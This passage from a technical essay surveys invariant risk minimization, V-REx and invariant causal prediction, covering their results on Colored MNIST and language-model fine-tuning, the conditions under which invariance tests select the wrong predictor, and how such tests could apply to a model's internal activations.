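IRM does worse on the earlier worked example, where only the variance of *X*₁ changed between environments. The predictor ½*X*₁ + ½*X*₂ has zero penalty in both environments and lower risk than *X*₁ alone, so IRM selects it, even though it failed when *X*₂ became noisy.

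More varied environments would help. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if the input has *d* dimensions and the representation has *r*, more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* sufficiently different environments guarantee that a relation invariant in training is invariant everywhere. With 100 input dimensions and a ten-dimensional representation, that means more than 100 environments. They had no such proof for nonlinear networks, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) later analyzed conditions under which IRM fails.

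### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green. The color agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. During training, then, color is a better predictor than shape. (The equivalent in CoinRun would be two groups of levels, with the coin at the right end in 80% of one group and 90% of the other.)

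The same task makes a second penalty easy to understand. A classifier that looks only at color makes 20% errors in the first environment and 10% in the second. Extend that line to an environment where color misleads 90% of the time, and the error is 90%. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed to flatten the line. Their V-REx objective for *m* environments is

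β × Var(*R*¹, …, *R*ᵐ) + Σ *R*ᵉ,

where Var is the variance of the risks and β sets how much it counts. A classifier that uses only shape has the same risk everywhere and pays no penalty. Training may have to raise the risk in the easiest environment to get there.

Krueger and colleagues ran both methods on Colored MNIST with the original settings.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
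|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Network trained on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without color | 75 | 75 |

Both penalties nearly removed the reliance on color. But the researchers note that some of these results came from tuning on the test set, and a developer can't tune on deployment data in advance. Success also depended heavily on the settings. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random settings at each difficulty level of harder versions of the task, where the mix of digits or of color shades also changed. At some of the hardest levels, IRM never did better than chance, while V-REx did so in 2% to 24% of trials.

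V-REx can fail when the target's noise differs between environments, as in the three-variable example. Predicting *Y* from its cause *X*₁ gives an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while copying the effect *X*₂ gives an error of 1 in both. V-REx therefore selects the effect over the cause, whatever the value of β. In simulations with this kind of noise, Krueger and colleagues also found that V-REx performed poorly, while IRM succeeded.

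### The record on standard benchmarks

Colored MNIST is an artificial task with a single known shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, tested such methods on a wider range of data (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Their DomainBed contained seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing among trained models. When they implemented ERM carefully, it matched the best results on all the datasets.

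Krueger and colleagues later added V-REx to the comparison on four of the datasets. On PACS, whose environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, ERM scored 85.7%, IRM 84.4% and V-REx 85.8%. Even on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, all three methods scored about 52%, within half a point of each other.

Krueger and colleagues chose models for this comparison by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, which probably explains much of the Colored MNIST result. Color still predicts the label better than shape does in that data, so this rule favors models that rely on color, the ones IRM is supposed to avoid. A developer who doesn't know what will change in deployment has no obviously better rule.

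Researchers are still revising IRM. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) let training adjust the strength of the penalty, and their version beat an earlier variant of IRM in most of their tests. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on text, in which IRM had no consistent advantage on natural shifts and helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of writing. It did better when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias.

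### Comparing reasoning instead of labels

In *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, gives two reasons for the method's limited success. First, a label such as "cow" or "camel" carries only a few bits of information, and many rules, stable and unstable, produce the same labels. Second, the two-level problem is hard to optimize, which forced researchers to use approximations such as IRMv1. Both reasons are plausible, but the choice of environments must matter too, because IRMv1 could still learn to ignore color in Colored MNIST, where each label carries only one bit.

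Lopez-Paz proposes applying the idea to language models after training, treating the context of a question as the environment. Given a description of a patient's symptoms, for example, the model would first list perspectives that could change the answer, such as those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. It would then answer from each perspective, writing out its reasoning, and extract what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it should decline to answer. Developers could also train the model further on the common answer. The procedure deliberately changes the context, unlike self-consistency, an existing technique that asks the same question repeatedly and takes a majority vote.

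The hope is that written reasoning will show which features a model used. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" doesn't reveal whether it used the bird or the lake behind it, but a language model might write that it cannot identify the bird and sees water in the background. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the model actually computed, a condition that Lopez-Paz states explicitly. The contexts also all come from one model, so they are not independent. An error that runs through the whole training corpus will appear in every answer and look invariant. Catching it would require other models, outside documents or experiments. The proposal is a sketch and includes no experiments.

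### Invariance in the training of language models

Other researchers have used invariance during training, and their results suggest when it helps. Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM under favorable conditions by freezing DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and training only a linear layer on top. In one series of tests, they inserted marker words that agreed with the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. When the task was to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, test accuracy was 11.7% with ERM and 67.2% with IRM.

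They repeated this with three datasets and three ways of creating the shortcut. IRM was more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data that resembled the training environments. It also did well with a natural shortcut, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. The researchers sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of those in one environment and 80% in the other. When they then reversed the link, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. IRM tended to work better the more the shortcut's reliability differed between environments, as Choe, Ham and Park had found with Colored MNIST in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020).

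IRM helped less when the shortcut carried meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. ERM scored 87% when the name appeared with its usual sentiment and 57% when it didn't. A strong IRM penalty changed these scores to 73% and 67%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 76% to 72%. A weaker penalty raised overall test accuracy by less than a percentage point and left the model much more sensitive to the names than the strong penalty did.

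Varied data can achieve a good deal without any penalty. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small language model on worked solutions from a larger one (distillation). The larger model rewrote each problem in four subjects (mathematics, medicine, law and science), which served as the environments, while keeping its logical structure the same. For each trainable weight in the small model, the method calculates the change indicated by each version, averages the four changes, and multiplies the average by exp(−τ*V*), where *V* is the variance between subjects and τ is a constant. The weight therefore changes by nearly the full average when the four changes are similar, and hardly at all when they differ widely.

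On unfamiliar material from four reasoning benchmarks, this method beat plain fine-tuning by 12 to 14 points. Most of the gain came from the rewritten problems, so, as with DomainBed, a good plain baseline removes much of the apparent advantage. On one benchmark, plain fine-tuning scored 65.1%, simple averaging over the rewritten four-subject data scored 75.1%, and the full method scored 79.4%. The data therefore contributed 10 of the 14.3 points, and suppressing disagreement contributed 4.3. Simple averaging also beat the paper's IRM and V-REx baselines, which scored 69.1% and 69.8%.

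### When equal scores are the wrong target

In safety training, different wordings of the same request are a natural choice of environments. A model may refuse a harmful request in plain words but comply when a user puts it in a role-play. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, grouped such wordings together. Some were in formats that a program can grade reliably, such as multiple choice. Others were open-ended, and another language model had to judge the answers. The plain baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average.

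Adding the V-REx penalty made the model worse. The penalty falls whenever the risks move closer together, whichever one moves, so training can close the gap by damaging performance on the reliable prompts. Wang and colleagues fixed this by using the reliable formats as an anchor. Their penalty is the squared difference between each open-ended risk and the anchor's risk. They treat the anchor's risk as a constant, so the penalty pushes only the open-ended risks to change.

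They then measured how often the model handled every wording of a request correctly, using new wordings from a different generator. On safety requests, the figure was 13.7% for plain GRPO, 8.8% with V-REx and 60.8% with the anchor. On moral dilemmas, it was 14.7%, 3.7% and 47.8%. The anchor's gains over the baseline are large, and the baseline trained on the same groups of prompts, so the data can't explain the difference here. The anchor didn't improve results on mathematics problems that resembled the training set (64.6% without it, 63.7% with it), probably because a program could already check most of those answers.

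Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found another problem with making scores equal. Their environments were pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, in cases where this should not affect the answer. One of their objectives penalizes half the squared difference between the two prompts' average rewards, which is V-REx's penalty for two environments, up to a constant factor. The rewards came from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences between answers to the same prompt. That training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so two equally good answers can get different scores, and the penalty then corrects for a difference in quality that doesn't exist. A refined objective swaps the demographic words in the answers and compares both sets of answers under the same prompt.

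Plain GRPO made the model more helpful and also more biased. All four objectives that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias, though none prevented it altogether, and they reached a similar reward on other prompts. The refined one did best in open-ended answers. Another objective pushed the model to predict the same next word under both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests of bias, but this invariance did not carry over to open-ended answers, where it did clearly worse because the two responses began alike and then drifted apart.

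### Outputs and internal mechanisms

Most of this evidence concerns outputs. Demir and colleagues examined responses and rewards, and Grunenwald and colleagues measured accuracy. In Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments, IRM changed how much weight the final layer gave the shortcut. The frozen part of the network was identical under ERM and IRM, so its activations still contained the shortcut, and a probe would find it just as easily with either method.

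The other two projects did look at activations. Wang and colleagues measured the average distance of the activations for different wordings of a request from their common center. It fell from 86.5 with plain GRPO to 71.5 with the anchor. Cheng and colleagues computed the variance of the activations across the four versions of a problem. It was 0.142 after plain fine-tuning, 0.072 after simple averaging on the four-subject data, and 0.031 with their full method.

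Both teams take this as a sign that the model has learned the underlying intent or logic. They may be right, but the measurements are correlational, and neither team replaced activations to test whether the behavior changed with them. Distances also shrink if all activations become smaller, and a small remaining difference can still determine the answer if it lies in a direction that later layers are sensitive to.

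## When does an invariance test accept the wrong predictor?

In the worked example with *X*₁, *X*₂ and *Y*, an unstable set passed the test, but another environment could have exposed it. An invariance test can accept the wrong predictor for other reasons, some of which persist no matter how many environments a developer collects.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label *y* is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities everywhere. Each example has some stable features *c* and some spurious features *s*, which follow normal distributions:

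*c* ~ N(*y* × *μ*, *σ*²)

*s* ~ N(*y* × *μ*ₑ, *σ*ₑ²).

The values of *μ* and *σ* never change, while *μ*ₑ and *σ*ₑ depend on the environment *e*. The network's input mixes *c* and *s* without losing information. If the mixing is linear, the best predictor based on *c* alone is the optimum of IRM only if there are more training environments than spurious features.

With fewer environments, a combination of spurious features can look stable. Suppose two spurious features each have independent noise of variance 1. Their means are 1 and 3 times the label in one environment, and 3 and 1 times the label in the other. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a mean of 4 times the label and a variance of 2 in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. If the only stable feature has a mean equal to the label and a variance of 1, and the two labels are equally common,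 that feature gives the right label 84% of the time and the sum gives it 99.8% of the time. IRM therefore selects a predictor that uses the sum. In a new environment with means of −1 and −3 times the label, the sum would give the wrong label 99.8% of the time.

A third environment with means of 2 and 1 would make the sum fail the test, because the sum's mean there is 3 instead of 4. Means of 2 and 2 would not, so the theorem has to exclude such coincidences. When the noise is the same everywhere, a weighted sum of spurious features passes only if its mean is the same in every environment. Each environment after the first therefore adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. Forcing all the weights to zero with *d* spurious features takes *d* equations, which requires *d* + 1 environments.

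For 100 input dimensions of which 90 are spurious, that means 91 environments. The earlier guarantee by Arjovsky and colleagues required more than 100, so the reduction is small here. It is much larger for photographs, because the new count depends on the number of spurious features instead of the number of pixels. Even so, few datasets have dozens of environments, and PACS has four.

A nonlinear predictor can also pass the test by using spurious features only on examples unlike those in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed one by placing a ball around the typical spurious feature values of each training environment. The predictor uses only the stable features for examples inside the balls and all features, as ERM would, for examples outside them. With 100 spurious features and balls of a suitable size, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside, so the IRMv1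 penalty is tiny. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every example falls outside and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate is about 97.5% or higher.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. As *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out, the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the network treat each as a special case. In Colored MNIST, every combination of shape and color occurs in both training environments, so no test image looks unfamiliar and the construction doesn't work. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, ERM would do just as well. IRM could still help in cases like Colored MNIST, where the inputs overlap but the training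 correlations don't cover the test correlation.

### More than one invariant predictor

Sometimes several predictors are truly invariant, and the one that does best in training does worse elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the label is again +1 or −1. The input *X*₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. The input *X*₂ takes the same values but equals 0 with probability 1/3 + 2*θ*, where *θ* differs between environments. In every environment, the average label is 0.3*X*₁ given *X*₁ alone and 0.3*X*₂ given *X*₂ alone. The label's relation to the two inputs together changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

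When the loss is half the squared error, predicting from *X*₁ gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and predicting from *X*₂ gives 0.47 + 0.09*θ*. If *θ* is −0.1 in training, *X*₂ has the lower loss, 0.461. If *θ* is 0.3 in deployment, its loss rises to 0.497, barely better than the 0.5 that comes from always predicting zero. The relation between *X*₂ and the label has not changed, but *X*₂ now equals 0 about 93% of the time, so it provides little information about the label.

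More training environments with a negative *θ* would not help, since *X*₂ would outperform *X*₁ in all of them. Invariant causal prediction would return no variables here, but IRM must select a predictor. A stricter test could require the label and the chosen feature to have the same joint distribution in every environment, which would select *X*₁ in this example. But this test would reject every predictor whenever label frequencies differ between environments, so it is too strict for many problems. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right kind of invariance depends on what is known about the possible environments.

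### When IRMv1 and IRM disagree

IRMv1 considers only rescaled outputs, whereas IRM considers every possible classifier on top of the representation. Kamath and colleagues show how much this difference can matter with a miniature Colored MNIST, in which the label, shape and color are each +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

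Write *a* for the network's output when shape and color are both +1, and *b* for its output when shape is +1 and color is −1. Opposite inputs get opposite outputs. If color misleads with probability *β*, the IRMv1 penalty for squared error is zero when

0.9*a*² + 0.1*b*² − 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* + *β*(*a* − *b*)(1 − 0.8(*a* + *b*)) = 0.

For this to hold at two values of *β*, the expression that multiplies *β* must be zero. Either *a* = *b*, so that the network ignores color, or *a* + *b* = 1.25. The first case gives IRM's answer, *a* = *b* = 0.8. The second gives *a* = 0.956 and *b* = 0.294, which depends on color but has zero penalty at every value of *β*, so more environments of this kind can't rule it out. It also has a lower training loss than IRM's answer, so a very strong penalty pushes the network toward it.

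In a test environment where color misleads 90% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for IRM's answer, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the color-dependent solution. The practical version of the invariance method therefore does worse than ordinary training. All three give the right label 90% of the time because the sign of the output follows shape, so the higher loss comes from poorer confidence rather than lower accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

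A developer can detect this failure by checking whether inputs that receive the same output have the same average label in every environment. When the color-dependent network outputs 0.294, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, which violates IRM's own condition.

With limited data, an exact invariance condition can also reject useful predictors. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the method worked and changed the error rates of shape and color by at most half a percentage point, to imitate sampling noise. After that change, only a predictor that always outputs zero met the exact condition for zero penalty. A usable test therefore needs some tolerance, which will also let through features that are only nearly invariant.

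### Hidden causes

More varied data can't fix a relation that depends on something the model doesn't observe. In an example by Kirk and Krueger, a model predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts. Of the people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream if it is sunny and 25% if it isn't, but the model has no information about the weather. Suppose it is sunny for 80% of the people in shorts in one town and for 20% in another. The share who buy ice cream is

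0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%

in the first town and 38% in the second. A model trained on equal numbers from both will predict 57.5%. More data makes that estimate more precise, but it remains wrong in both towns. Including data from the place of deployment doesn't solve the problem either, if the developer pools it with data from elsewhere. The model would need to know which town each person is in, or what the weather is.

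*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, an online comment on this argument, objects that a deep network can discover hidden variables. It might infer something like sunshine because shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together. One of the argument's authors replied that a network trained on fixed data can't identify the right hidden variables without environment labels or data from interventions. For prediction, the objection seems right whenever the inputs contain traces of the hidden variable. A network with sunscreen among its inputs can predict ice cream well in both towns without representing why they are related. If there are no such traces, no training method can recover the weather. The reply is more convincing about decisions, because predicting well from shorts and sunscreen doesn't show what would happen if someone handed out shorts.

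An invariance test would correctly reject shorts in this example, because 77% and 38% are very different. But if the share of sunny days were the same in every town, shorts would predict ice cream equally well everywhere, so they would pass the test and IRM would use them. The relation would then fail as soon as people wore shorts for some other reason, such as a school uniform.

Invariant causal prediction can make the same mistake even when the weather differs. Suppose people wear shorts whenever it is sunny and never otherwise, and 90% of them buy ice cream on sunny days and 25% on other days. Wearing shorts then matches the weather exactly, so the relation between shorts and ice cream is the same in every town. The empty set of predictors fails the invariance test because people in sunnier towns buy more ice cream. If shorts are the only variable in the data, the method will report them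 as a cause. This doesn't violate its formal guarantee, since shorts do have a stable relation to the target, but inferring causation from that stability requires that no hidden variable influence both. Only an environment that changes what people wear, independently of the weather, would expose the error.

### The direction of causation

ICP and IRM look for features such that, once they are known, the label has the same distribution, or at least the same average, in every environment. This condition makes sense if the features cause the label, but it can reject the right features if the label causes them.

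*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a system that examined photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes in 11 clinics in Thailand. Lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops differed between clinics, and a good system should ignore these differences. The disease causes the damaged blood vessels in the photograph, so the label causes the input. Suppose that damage is visible in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every clinic. If 10% of a clinic's patients are sick, a patient with visible damage has a 50% chance of being sick. If half of them are sick, the chance is 90%. The system should look for visible damage, but this feature fails the condition that ICP and IRM use, because the chance that a patient with damage is sick varies between clinics even though the rates of damage among sick and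 healthy patients stay the same.

Wang and Veitch studied environments that differ only in a hidden variable linking the label to the factors a model should ignore. They proved that this setting allows three kinds of causal structure, and that a representation unaffected by those factors meets a different condition in each.

| Causal structure | Example | What must be the same in every environment |
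|---|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | A disease and a photograph of the retina | The distribution of the representation among examples with the same label |
| The inputs cause the label, which also depends on the hidden variable | The text of a product review and whether readers found it helpful | The distribution of the representation |
| The inputs include causes and effects of the label | A disease and a large set of medical tests | The distribution of the label, given the representation |

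A predictor can meet the right condition and still be unreliable. When the label causes the inputs, the shift in the mix of labels limits how much the error can grow, and that growth is often tolerable. In the helpful-review case, the hidden variable can change how readers respond to the same text, so there may be no predictor that works everywhere. The best predictor is the same in all environments only in the medical-test case.

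Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, found a similar split when the developer knows which attribute the model should ignore. Suppose a model should judge whether a film review is positive without regard to the film's genre. If 80% of romantic comedy reviews and 50% of horror reviews are positive, a perfect model will give positive verdicts at different rates for the two genres, so a penalty on that difference would penalize correct verdicts. The penalty should instead compare the model's verdicts across genres separately among positive reviews and among negative ones.

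For helpful votes, the opposite holds. Suppose that half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their tone, and a model predicts helpfulness from detail alone. Let readers find 90% of detailed and 50% of other reviews helpful when the tone is upbeat, and 60% and 20% when it is grumpy, because upbeat reviews come mostly from a product whose buyers vote more generously. Among the helpful reviews, 64% of the upbeat ones are detailed and 75% of the grumpy ones are. A penalty that compared tones separately among helpful and unhelpful reviews would therefore punish a model that ignores tone. (If the association between tone and votes came from how someone selected the reviews, and not from a hidden cause, the separate comparison could be the right one after all.)

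Wang and Veitch show that a mismatch can lead IRMv1 to rely on the wrong feature. In their version of the miniature Colored MNIST, the label caused both shape and color, and the share of negative labels ranged from 10% to 90% across environments. Shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. Color agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time in the four training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. IRMv1 learned to rely heavily on color, and its outputs correspond to a test accuracy of 42.5%. A modified version, which first reweights the examples so that each label is equally common in every environment, nearly ignored color and reached the best possible accuracy, 75%.

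They then reversed the first arrow, so that shape caused the label. This time ordinary IRMv1 ignored color, and the reweighted version always output zero because reweighting had made the relation between shape and label unstable. Many developers routinely rebalance labels, often without documenting it, and doing so changes the causal structure that IRM assumes. The issue doesn't appear in the original Colored MNIST because its labels are equally common in every environment, so both versions give the same answer.

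*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) suggests a way to recognize the right condition when the structure is unknown. A model can meet the correct condition and remain accurate, but it must discard predictive information to meet an incorrect one. The predictor that always output zero would be easy to catch this way, but not the one that relied on color, whose outputs give an average training accuracy of 81%, compared with 75% from shape alone. A drop in training accuracy also doesn't prove that the condition is wrong, because removing a real shortcut lowers accuracy too.

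Data augmentation avoids the question of direction. A developer alters the training inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing the brightness of a retinal photograph, and trains the network to represent the altered versions identically. Wang and Veitch proved that this works for all three structures if the alterations affect only the factors the network should ignore and cover every value those factors can take. Real alterations rarely meet both conditions, since changing the color of a bird in a photograph may make it look like another species, and nobody can list every irrelevant way photographs differ. Augmentation that only partly meets these conditions often still helps, which is consistent with augmentation's good record on benchmarks.

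### Useful features that the test discards

A predictor can also be too invariant. Veitch and colleagues point out that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model that must give the same answer whatever the tone has to ignore any detail that results from the tone, even if that detail helps predict helpfulness in every environment. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the developer wanted the model to ignore tone.

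Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, describe a different problem they call over-invariance. A network may keep only some of the stable features because those are enough in training, even though the others would have helped in deployment. For example, a model that recognizes cows only by their heads can fail when a fence hides the head.

To look for this, Wang and colleagues created data with eight stable features and eight spurious ones. They measured how strongly the network's representation responded to each pair of stable features when all other inputs were set to zero. The responses were very uneven under both IRMv1 and V-REx. The penalties may not have caused this, because even the noisiest stable feature identified the label about 98% of the time, so a network trained by any method could predict well without using all eight.

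As a remedy, Wang and colleagues combine an invariance penalty with contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent two randomly altered copies of the same input similarly and different inputs differently. This encourages the network to retain more detail about each input. Some of that detail may be spurious, so the method sets part of the representation to zero during the contrastive step. They report better generalization on 12 datasets of text, images and graphs.

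### Inputs outside the tested range

A relation may hold in every environment tested and change beyond them. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a network that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers without error but fails on four-digit numbers. There are only 64 pairs of three-digit numbers, so the network may have memorized a table, or it may have learned the correct procedure for three digits and do something else with longer numbers. However a developer sorted the 64 pairs into environments, a memorized table would pass the invariance test, and so would the correct procedure.

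Kamath and colleagues asked when invariance in some environments implies invariance in others. They described each environment by a parameter *θ*, such as the share of images in which color misleads, and showed that invariance may not carry over even if the data change with *θ* without jumps. In their example, *θ* ranges from 0 to 1, and a predictor is invariant at every value below ¼ but not over the whole range, so even infinitely many training environments with *θ* below ¼ would not reveal the problem.

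The guarantee is much stronger if the probabilities are analytic functions of *θ*. The values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere, as with polynomials, so it can't be flat up to ¼ and then rise. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two different environments are then enough for IRM to identify the relations that hold at all values of *θ*. For the weaker condition behind IRMv1, the proof needs a whole range of training environments.

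If CoinRun environments differed only in the share of levels with the coin at the right end, every probability would be a linear, and therefore analytic, function of that share. Training with shares of 80% and 90% could then reveal which relations would hold at 10%. But changing the share would never produce a level with two coins or none. The theorem covers new values of a known kind of change, while a developer also has to worry about kinds that never occurred in training.

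### Where environments come from

Every method so far needs someone to divide the data into environments. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who wrote in 2014 that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing them. In the social sciences, deciding which subpopulations to compare is a large part of the research. Lopez-Paz also draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that scientists learn a law and the changes it should withstand at the same time. On this view, a developer starts with a rough guess at the relevant environments and revises it when a relation thought to be stable fails.

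Some methods try to infer the environments from the data. EIIL, which Creager and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains an ordinary model. It then sorts the examples into groups that make this model's IRM penalty as large as possible, and trains a new model with those groups as environments. In pooled Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, so the ordinary model relies on color. Sorting tends to put the images where color agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. Color's agreement with the label then changes completely between the groups, while shape's stays at 75% in both. IRM on these groups will keep shape and drop color, as intended.

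The method succeeds here because the ordinary model relied on the wrong feature, color. If shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, the ordinary model would rely on shape. The groups would then make shape look unstable and color look stable, and IRM would keep color. We can't tell from the pooled data which division is right, because swapping the roles of shape and color describes the data equally well. Choosing between them requires outside information, such as when or where someone collected each example, or a developer's belief that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. That belief is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about the network and the task that can't be confirmed from the inferred environments.

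A developer can look for each of these failures, although no single check is conclusive.

| Failure | Symptom | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few environments | Accuracy falls when something new varies | Leave out each environment in turn; count the things that could vary |
| Different behavior on unfamiliar inputs | The penalty is near zero, but the model behaves like ERM far from the training data | Test on an environment that barely overlaps with the others |
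| Several invariant predictors | Different stable predictors do best in different environments | List all the predictors that pass and compare their losses |
| IRMv1 accepts an unstable predictor | The same output goes with different average labels | Compare average labels at each output, by environment |
| A hidden cause that varies | No set passes, or pooled predictions are wrong in every environment | Measure the hidden variable or fit each environment separately |
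| A stable hidden common cause | A predictor passes, but changing it has no effect on the target | Intervene on the predictor |
| Wrong causal direction | Results change when the labels are rebalanced | Compare label frequencies; work out what causes what |
| Over-invariance | Accuracy falls when one familiar cue is missing | Hide the cues one at a time |
| Change beyond the tested range | The model passes every test and fails on longer or more extreme inputs | Test at the extremes and state the range |
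| Badly chosen environments | A different grouping selects different features | Repeat the test with groupings based on time, place or source |

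## How would the test be applied to the inside of a model?

To apply the invariance test to a trained network, an analyst can use internal features as the predictors and the model's own output as the target. Let *h* be the values of a set of features on some input, and *y* the model's output on that input. The set passes if

Pₑ(*y* | *h*) is the same in every environment *e*.

To forecast a model's behavior, an analyst needs to use the model's output as the target of the test. Invariant causal prediction and IRM normally use the correct answer instead, such as the label "cow" or the reward in a game. The choice of target can change the result, as it does for a CoinRun agent that always runs to the right. A feature that tracks the right end of the level fails the test if the target is the reward, because moving the coin changes how the right end relates to the reward. The same feature can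 pass if the target is the agent's move. To forecast whether the behavior will be correct, the analyst needs the correct answer as well as the model's output.

The imaginary coin agent is a simple test case. It scores the move "right" as *u* − 3 × max(0, *v*), where *u* measures the open ground ahead and *v* measures how far behind the character a visible coin lies. Suppose there are two environments of ordinary training levels, one spacious and one cramped. The coin is never behind the character in either, so the score always equals *u*. The sets {*u*} and {*u*, *v*} pass the test, while the empty set and {*v*} fail, so the answer is the intersection of the passing sets, {*u*}. If a third environment is added in which the coin is sometimes behind the character, the same value of *u* goes with different scores. {*u*} then fails, and the answer becomes {*u*, *v*}.

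That example leaves out a problem that every real network has. All internal features are computed from the same input, so the input is a common cause of them all. Suppose the agent also has a feature *w* that always equals *u* but has no connection to the output. Then {*w*} passes the test wherever {*u*} does, so *u* drops out of the intersection. No set of levels can separate the two features, because they match on every level.

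### Why a whole layer always passes

A frozen network computes each layer from the one before, so its output is a fixed function of all the activations in any one layer:

*y* = *F*⁽ˡ⁾(*a*⁽ˡ⁾).

The function *F*⁽ˡ⁾ contains only the weights of the later layers, which are the same in every environment. For a language model, *y* can be the list of probabilities for the next token, and the layer includes the activations at every position in the text. Once we know the whole layer, knowing the environment adds no information about the output. A whole layer therefore passes the test in any collection of environments, whatever the network has learned, and even if it is untrained.

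Layers 3 and 10 both pass for this reason. They share no variables, so the intersection of the passing sets is empty and invariant causal prediction identifies no cause. Collecting more kinds of input doesn't help, since no input can change the weights between the two layers.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, worked out which environments would keep the test from returning an empty answer. Under two conditions, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the target and none of its effects, so their intersection is the full set of direct causes. One condition is that every set that omits a direct cause fails in some environment. The direct causes of a network's output are the activations in its last hidden layer. The set of layer 3 activations includes none of them and still passes in every environment, so this condition doesn't hold.

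An analyst could meet the condition by disturbing the network between layers. If one environment overwrites layer 7 with random values, layer 3 no longer determines the output, but layer 7 still does. After the analyst does this at every layer, only sets that contain the last hidden layer would remain. The analyst would then correctly conclude that the last hidden layer causes the output, but this would not help predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

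Another remedy for empty intersections works no better here. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) takes the union of all minimally invariant sets, which are sets that pass the test but contain no smaller set that passes. This union contains only direct or indirect causes of the target. In the earlier example where *X*₂ could substitute for *X*₃, it would recover all three causes. But almost every activation in a network is an indirect cause of the output, so the guarantee rules out almost none of them.

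The underlying problem is the size of the unit being tested. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can describe any model as a causal diagram with one hidden variable, whose rule is the entire model. That description is always accurate but explains nothing. The test is informative only about features much smaller than a layer, or about abstract variables with few values, such as whether the coin is behind the character.

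Even a single direction can be too large a unit. With exact arithmetic, almost any direction takes a different value on every possible input, so a complicated enough function could recover the output from that one number. An analyst must therefore limit how the feature may relate to the output, for example to a straight line or a few ranges of values. Flexible tests can also have high error rates. Patel tried two natural designs that should have rejected truly invariant sets 5% of the time, but they rejected them 49% and 100% of the time.

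### Overwriting activations

Networks are easier to experiment on than the usual subjects of causal inference. An analyst can set any activation in a network to any value, rerun the same input, and observe the result. An economist has to work with the environments that happened to occur, and in the yeast data that Peters and colleagues used, every deleted gene required its own strain.

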